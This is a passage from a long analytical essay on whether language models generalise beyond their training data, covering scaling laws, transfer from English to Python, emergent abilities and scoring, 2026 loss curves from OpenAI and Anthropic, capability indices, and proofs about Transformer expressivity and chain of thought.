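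A skill that never helps in training has $p_k = 0$, so no amount of data reaches the threshold. More parameters don't help either, because nothing in training leads the network to use them for that skill. This does not prove the critics right, because a new task might need only skills that the model has already learned for other purposes. Michaud and colleagues give the example of predicting what follows "2534 + 7261 =". Memorising sums becomes very inefficient as the numbers get larger, so a network can do better by learning to add. A network that learns to add can then add pairs of numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

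The basic theory treats skills as independent and assumes that each example calls for only one. Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, when a model learns a rare skill depends on more than the skill's frequency. Training on apparently unrelated material could also help, which the narrow version of the coverage claim rules out.

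### Why a smooth curve favours neither side

All three terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula refer to the distribution of text used for training. They fitted the formula to the training loss, which was equivalent to held-out loss because their models saw most of the text no more than once. In the notation of the first section, it describes $R_P$ but does not determine $R_Q$.

The sine example shows how little the shape of such a curve reveals. Suppose that the measurements contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ measurements, where $n$ is large, the average squared error on held-out measurements from the same interval is approximately

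$$\sigma^2 + 0.00002 + \frac{6\sigma^2}{n}$$

for the degree-five polynomial, and

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{3\sigma^2}{n}$$

for the learner that fits $A\sin(\omega x + \varphi)$. The 6 and 3 are the numbers of parameters. Each curve falls smoothly towards a floor, and the floors are almost identical. Yet the polynomial's error at $2\pi$ settles at about 23, while the other learner's error there goes to zero. Someone who saw only the two curves could not tell which learner had found the periodic rule.

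Average loss also gives almost no weight to rare tasks. If the loss on one token in a million fell from 5 to 1, the average would fall by 0.000004. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by roughly 0.02 between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. A model could gain or fail to gain thousands of abilities this rare without visibly changing the loss curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss falls smoothly while performance on individual tasks, even in established tests, may improve, level off or get worse.

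So a scaling law does not refute the fit claim, but it does not support it either, because a learner that found general rules could produce the same curve. For the same reason, a flattening of the curve would not mean that models had stopped becoming more general.

### Loss on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models outside the training distribution. They trained the models only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, then tested them on books, Wikipedia and a broader sample of the web. Loss on these texts fell almost in parallel with loss on the training distribution. They describe the gap as roughly constant, though one of their graphs shows it growing very slowly. The gap depended on how well a model predicted held-out text from the training distribution, not on the model's depth or how long it had trained.

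This counts against a very strict version of the fit claim, which says that improvement does not extend beyond the exact training mixture. But it is modest evidence of transfer, because books and encyclopedia articles share most of their grammar, vocabulary and subject matter with web pages. These tests probably belong near the second rung of the ladder in the previous section, known kinds in unfamiliar proportions. The gap is also hard to interpret. Part of it may come from a failure to transfer, and part from some texts being inherently less predictable, even for a model trained only on them.

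Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing models on the same target. They pretrained some networks on English text and then trained them further on a limited amount of code in the programming language Python. They trained other networks of the same sizes on Python alone. For each pretrained network, they calculated how much additional Python an identical network without pretraining would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that

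$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{0.38},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in the further training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $k \approx 19{,}000$.

For a network with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, or 470 times the Python in its training data. (Hernandez and colleagues read a value closer to 1,000 times from their graph.) For a network ten times larger, $D_T$ would be about 2.4 times as large. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, increasing network size stopped helping networks without pretraining but kept improving the pretrained ones.

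This scaling law comes closest to measuring generality as the first section defines it, because it concerns how much a model can do in an unfamiliar domain with little new experience. Larger models needed less Python to reach a given loss, which is evidence against the fit claim. But loss doesn't show whether the models could write working programs.

The English text may have contained some Python, which could explain the apparent transfer. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, the amount that would have accounted for their larger models' performance before any further training. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer. But another explanation also fits. If pretraining on text made each character of Python worth 3.5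 characters, stray Python amounting to about 0.09% of the text would produce the same result. Most of the benefit would still come from the text, but the models would already have seen some Python.

The coverage of the pretraining data also mattered a great deal. When half of the data consisted of code in other programming languages, the exponent for model size remained 0.38, but transfer increased. In the example above, $D_T$ would be nearly four times as large. To get the same gain from size alone, a network pretrained on English would need about 34 times as many parameters. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on target data is much better than training on related data.

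The law also has limits. It covers only one target, and only cases where Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained networks ended up worse than networks trained on Python alone, as if pretraining had set them in their ways. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula,

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ measures the amount of pretraining, $f$ the amount of data from the new domain, and the other letters are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with $A$ but leaves $G$ untouched, so $G$ represents what a model can learn only from the new domain. The ratio of $G$ to $A$ is a property of a particular pair of domains, which researchers can measure. That is more useful than asking whether pretraining transfers in general.

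### What the theories leave unexplained

Researchers have not settled on the exact formula or its cause. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds separate terms for model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact, as they do in Kaplan and colleagues' version. On one collection of training runs, this formula cut the error of distant extrapolations to about a sixth when fitted to a restricted set of runs, but barely reduced it when fitted to the full set. A theory that derives separate, additive terms may therefore be explaining an approximation. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how existing theories apply to large language models.

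In several studies, the exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed its loss only slightly. Sharma and Kaplan noted that LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, improve with size at a similar rate to Transformers, though Transformers predict better late in a long passage. By contrast, Bahri and colleagues found that switching datasets or adding noise to the images strongly changed image classifiers' exponents, while merging the categories that the classifiers had to recognise did not.

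*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which the data determine the exponent. The model fits a linear function of many features, and the variance of the $j$-th feature is proportional to $j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When there are fewer examples than features, the error after training on $n$ examples is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. More examples let the model learn features with smaller variances. But a linear model with fixed features can't explain why Transformers and LSTMs, which learn their own features, end up with similar exponents.

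The pattern may extend from loss to capabilities. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If this holds widely, it lends some support to the coverage claim, because changing the data would be the main way to change what a model can do at a given loss. It doesn't establish the ceiling claim. Similar slopes could mean that the architectures tested share a limitation, or that the slope reflects the structure of the text and would be much the same for any good learner. The second explanation becomes more likely the more accurately researchers can predict slopes from measurements of the text alone.

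## Does better prediction bring new abilities?

The last section gave evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities. That leaves open what a lower loss brings. Researchers first debated whether new abilities arrive suddenly. More recently, the leading developers have published figures showing how closely ability correlates with loss.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

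In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where accuracy rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

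A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. They also made similar jumps appear in image networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

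Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its success on each step is independent of the others. Suppose also that its average loss per step, $\ell$, halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Its typical chance of getting a step right is $e^{-\ell}$, so its chance of getting all ten right is $e^{-10\ell}$.

| Computation | Loss per step | One step right | All ten right |
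|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 73% |

The chance of getting a single step right rises from 37% for the smallest model to 61% for the second, but a test of a hundred such tasks might not show this improvement. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would have about an even chance of scoring zero too. If both did, someone who saw only those scores might conclude that scale had no effect.

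The abilities are just as real under Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A proof with one wrong step out of ten, for example, is invalid. The explanation also doesn't show that every ability grows smoothly beneath that score, since the subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset did not.

Researchers can also forecast success on a task if they have a finer measure than one pass or fail per question. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for mathematics and coding problems with pass-at-$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With a hundred attempts per task, the second model in the table would succeed on about half the tasks, so its progress would be visible. The paper tests three formulas for predicting the pass-at-$k$ of the model trained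 with the most computation from models trained with less. One formula uses training computation, another model size and number of training tokens, and the third the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution.

All of this requires someone to have thought of the task and written a test for it, so people can use the calculation to predict only the abilities they already know how to measure.

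### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that techniques such as reinforcement learning mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to track log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined in the first section. OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

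According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a longer summary, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level. The table below also converts each loss $\ell$ to the typical probability of the correct token, $e^{-\ell}$.

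| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective chains of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Not yet known |

It may seem odd that so much could depend on a rise from 40% to 47%. But the difference compounds. Over a stretch of 100 tokens, a loss that is lower by 0.15 per token makes the actual text $e^{15}$, or about three million, times as probable. (This is not the chance of writing a working program, because many different texts would work.)

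The published average also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. Many tokens in code, such as closing brackets, are almost certain. If 70% of the tokens added nothing to the loss, the typical probability the model gave the correct token on the other 30% would have risen from about 5% to 8%. Those harder tokens might be the places where a programmer has to work something out, but the average doesn't show whether they are.

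Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, and finds it fascinating that it still correlates so well with perceived performance. The correlation is more interesting because the test text is code from one company, while the abilities include mathematics. But OpenAI's models also train on a great deal of mathematics, so the correlation is no evidence of transfer from code to mathematics. OpenAI had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, so the two models differed in more than their loss.

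Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the table, because the abilities in the right-hand column were filled in afterwards and a different list might have looked just as natural.

### The faster fall in 2026

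*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

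The exact ratio is fairly uncertain. METR puts it at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line covers less than a year, and the earlier line smooths out uneven progress. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

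That long flat stretch suggests an unexciting explanation for the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. In this account, the gains from two years of ordinary research then appeared together in a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, and OpenAI could quickly use the computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

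One rival explanation is that AI has started to speed up the research. According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI already contributes ideas for pretraining algorithms. Both explanations could be partly right, but catching up happens once, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve.

The published chart plots loss against date, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better data or training methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

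Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, 2026. It runs from the first Claude model, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account reasonably well, since a company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. The two companies measured loss on different text, so we can compare how fast their losses fell but not the losses themselves.

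### Gains at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, introduced Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. To show how much loss omits, Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on a capability index.

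The index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its usual form, the method gives each model an ability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known results, with an expected score of

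$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models and benchmarks share one scale, so the method can rate a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not strictly comparable with Epoch's, as the companion page *Epoch AI* notes. But the two roughly agree for these models. The losses and Anthropic scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article.

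| Model | Loss of base model | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and about 18 points higher on Epoch's. That is about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o3, like o1 before it, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

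The ten-step calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of getting a long multiplication right straight away. If it instead writes out ten intermediate steps and gets each right 99% of the time, its chance rises to about 90%. Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to write out the steps. But the loss on ordinary text doesn't have to change, because OpenAI measures it on the base model, which has to predict each token without first writing any reasoning.

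Loss still matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores about ten points higher. That advantage remains useful if developers later add reinforcement learning. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge that later training lets the model access.

### Ivanov's regression

With a few pairs of models, it's hard to separate the effect of loss from everything else that changed. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, used a larger sample. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. For each, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model on text that had appeared after every model's training data ended, then fitted the equation

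$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + c\,t,$$

where $L$ is the loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and $t$ is the release date in years.

The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores ($R^2 = 0.90$). The estimate of $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so if two of these models had the same loss, one released a year later would typically score about seven points higher. Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by about 13.3 points a year. Gains at fixed loss were therefore about 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. They were about 42% as fast as Epoch's figure of 16.6 points a year for the best models of any kind.

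The $R^2$ measures the fit of the whole equation, including the release date, so loss alone may explain less than 90% of the variation. The date is a proxy for improvements outside pretraining, which may include training aimed at the kinds of task in the benchmarks. The sample is also small, with 19 models from a few developers, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, both this result and the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggest that a large part of recent progress came without lower loss.

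### Why the two measures sped up at different times

Ability can also improve faster without a matching fall in loss. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of the later period. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by nine or ten points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 50 points a year or more, about three times the trend that Epoch measured. Two models are a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the mismatch is large.

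On December 5, 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They hypothesise that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use additional output tokens. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output tokens for a while, then shifted towards better single-token prediction. The index depends on both abilities, so it could rise steadily while the source of progress changed. Another possibility is that the index measures faster progress poorly once the strongest models solve most of its benchmarks.

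A comparison between companies somewhat supports the idea that reinforcement learning raises scores separately from pretraining. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noted that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Many people credit the later change to coding agents that help with AI development. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't simply be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

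### Can the loss figures be trusted?

OpenAI's test set is private code, so a model can't get a low loss by memorising a copy found on the web. But OpenAI admits that the set is small, and all of it comes from one company. The small size matters less for comparing models than for measuring their absolute loss, because every model predicts the same text.

Tokenizers could be a bigger problem. Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how much text each token holds. If a new tokenizer's tokens are 5% longer, the same total loss is spread over about 5% fewer tokens, and an average of 0.90 becomes about 0.945. That change is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are longer, the chart understates the progress made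 around 2024. That could make the earlier trend look too flat, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. He also points out that recent training focuses more on code, so a loss measured on code could fall faster than the loss on other text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it's possible.

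Ivanov's data partly answer Ord. Ivanov measured each model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes it less likely that code badly distorts the ranking of models. But Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, and a strong correlation between losses doesn't show that they all fell equally fast in 2026. OpenAI could answer Ord more directly by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

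Losses on any fixed test set are also hard to compare between models trained on different data, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore used ten fairly easy benchmarks to estimate how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data. It found that better data was worth a 12-fold increase in computation, and better architectures and training methods a 3.7-fold increase. The models tested were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. But a falling loss curve for successive commercial models still reflects changes in data as well as scale.

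Developers could also change a model's loss without changing its ability. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. A model that already ranks the right token first can lower its loss by raising that token's probability from 60% to 80%, without changing its first choice.

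### Consequences for the fit claim

In the figures above, models with lower loss on a company's private code are also, on the whole, better at mathematics, security research and the many tasks that make up the ECI. This makes it hard to believe the crudest form of the fit claim, that a better predictor of text is better only at predicting text.

A more careful critic can accept this. The ECI measures breadth, since it doesn't account for how much experience a model needed. If the benchmark tasks resemble material in the training data, the fit claim predicts better scores on them. None of the published curves comes from the kind of test proposed in the first section, which requires a fixed training mixture. The strongest evidence against the careful critic's view therefore has to come from elsewhere, including the mathematical discoveries.

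The gains at equal loss cause a different problem for the critics. If ability depended only on how closely a model fits its pretraining text, GPT-4o and o3 should have been about equally capable. The critic can reply that reinforcement learning has its own training distribution, and that o3 improved on the kinds of task OpenAI rewarded. Some evidence supports this. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures of progress, the only one that showed no acceleration came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But a critic who gives this reply no longer holds that low loss explains everything, and relies instead on the coverage claim, which needs evidence about whether training on one kind of task helps with others.

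The case for scaling also has a weakness, which is that a model's loss roughly predicts how capable it will be compared with its predecessors, but not what it will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't say which ones. A much better test of the idea that prediction error measures intelligence would be to publish in advance a list of specific problems that models at that level will and won't solve.

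## Does it matter that the architecture stays the same?

Nearly all the language models compared so far are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Newer models have more and wider layers, but each layer still does the same two things. An attention step lets every position in the text take in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. According to the ceiling claim, because the design stays the same, a larger model that is still trained to predict the next token and still has its parameters frozen before use should be a better version of the same machine, without a new kind of ability.

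In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that training fills a network with facts and small text-processing programs, and that a prompt acts as an address for retrieving some of them. On this account, a model that seems to learn a task from examples in its prompt is retrieving a program it already had. As evidence, he notes that base models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. He also attributes mistakes in long addition to the architecture, arguing that a chain of smooth transformations suits perception better than step-by-step logic such as carrying digits.

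This argument doesn't distinguish between what a Transformer could compute with the best possible parameters and what it computes after training. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about what it could compute.

### What a large enough network can represent

Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in several versions from 1989 onwards. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network $g$ with a single hidden layer such that $|f(x)-g(x)| < \varepsilon$ throughout the region. The fixed function $\sigma$ in the layer can be almost any function that isn't a polynomial.

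The theorem sets no limit on how large the network may need to be. If a network's units replace negative numbers with zero, its output is a curve made of straight pieces, and each unit can add one bend. About 18 pieces can approximate the sine from −π to π as closely as the degree-five polynomial did. Covering −100 to 100 with pieces of the same width takes about 560, and with many input variables the number can become astronomical. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

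The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. A finite network of this kind has a last bend, after which its curve is a straight line, so no such network, however large, can follow a sine wave forever. A single unit can if $\sigma$ is the sine function. Changing the design can remove a ceiling that scaling can't, so the ceiling claim is at least coherent. The question is whether language models have a ceiling like this on tasks that matter.

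### Five cups and one pass

Receiving a longer input than any in training is one natural way for a language model to leave the training region. For example, a model might be told which of five cups in a row hides a coin, given a long list of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on), and asked where the coin ends up. A person would go through the swaps in order. A Transformer that answers immediately has only one round of computation per layer, however long the list is, though it can work on every position at once in each round.

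Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the number of digits in the Transformer's internal calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that such proofs basically work by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits. A fixed number of layers then gives a circuit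 of fixed depth.

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. Most complexity theorists expect NC1 to be larger than TC0. If it is, no fixed Transformer can answer the cup question in one pass for lists of every length, and neither more training data nor wider layers of any fixed width would help. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more moving objects in a video is just as hard. With four cups the problem is in TC0, because rearrangements of four items have a structure that allows a parallel shortcut. This difference between four and five is also why there is a general formula for equations of the fourth degree but not of the fifth.

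This limit supports the critics less than it seems to. It depends on an unproved conjecture, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A network can combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and 256,000 take eighteen. If each round needs a layer or two, a network with a few dozen layers has enough for any list that fits in a typical context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Developers also add layers as part of ordinary scaling, and each extra round doubles the length of list a network can handle.

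Trained networks sometimes find this method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), researchers trained Transformers to output the arrangement after every step in a sequence of permutations. The networks learned to combine neighbouring steps in this tree-like way, and some also checked whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible arrangements. When a real model loses track of the cups, the cause is therefore more likely to be what it learned than the limit on its depth. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the bound does not establish why models err on finite inputs, and that trained models often learn shortcuts that work at training lengths and fail beyond them.

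Long addition is a clearer case. It is in TC0, since a circuit can work out all the carries at once, as the adders in computer chips do. So the addition errors Chollet describes are failures of learning, and the architecture's fixed depth doesn't explain them.

Other architectures share this limit. State-space models such as Mamba, the best-known alternative to the Transformer, are also restricted to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallelizable as the Transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Parallel computation makes training on enormous datasets practical, but it may also limit what a model can do in a single pass.

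### Writing the steps down

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in the same work that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Suppose the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap. It can then work out each new order from the previous one and the next swap, which takes a small, fixed amount of computation. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use its full depth again at every step.

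*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small Transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five items. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task, even with few layers.

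To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more information during training, Li and colleagues trained another group on the same intermediate arrangements as target answers, but without letting these models feed their answers back in. These models did no better than chance in most settings, so the benefit came from the extra serial computation. This fits an earlier finding they cite, that a model that writes a row of dots as long as a worked solution does no better than one that answers immediately. The dots don't help because they carry no intermediate result forward.

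How far the limit lifts depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute as the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$. Some of their results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how each layer normalises its numbers.

| Written steps | Problems within reach |
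|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Tracking anything with a fixed, finite set of states, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

So if the usual conjectures hold, an unchanged architecture can solve a larger class of problems once people use it differently. This refutes the simplest version of the ceiling claim, which infers a fixed set of abilities from a fixed design. These results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that models will learn them.

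*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines which problems an idealised learner is sure to solve at greater lengths after training on shorter examples with written steps. With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, these are again only problems in TC0. A model has trouble finding its place in a long text and finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. In the cup problem, it might do each swap correctly but lose track of which one comes next.

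Their remedy does not change the architecture. They give each location its own label, called a signpost, and have the model record changes in value as well as the values themselves. If the supply of labels grows with the problem, the guarantee extends to anything a computer can calculate. In their experiments, small Transformers trained from scratch failed to extend their written reasoning to longer problems, including permutation problems, but did better with signposts and change records. Putting the same ideas in the prompt also helped existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On these tasks, much of what had looked like a limit on reasoning was due to the format of the writing.

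### New programs on the same hardware

A computer's processor has a fixed set of basic operations, but installing a new program lets it do new things. Defenders of scaling argue that neural networks are similar, because the architecture fixes the basic operations and training writes the program into the parameters.

The comparison holds even when the parameters are frozen. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) hand-designed a Transformer that reads a description of any TC0 circuit in its prompt and runs that circuit on an input. Its parameters never change, but it can run programs that its designers never thought of, so a static network isn't limited to looking things up. Researchers have studied the internals of small trained networks to find out whether gradient descent produces anything similar.

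The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small Transformers trained on part of such an arithmetic table first memorised the training examples and failed on the rest. Much later in training, the models suddenly began to get the rest right, which Power and colleagues called grokking.

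Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues then worked out what one of these networks was doing, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on the 113-hour clock. The finished network performed addition as a rotation:

1. It turned each number $a$ into a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$.

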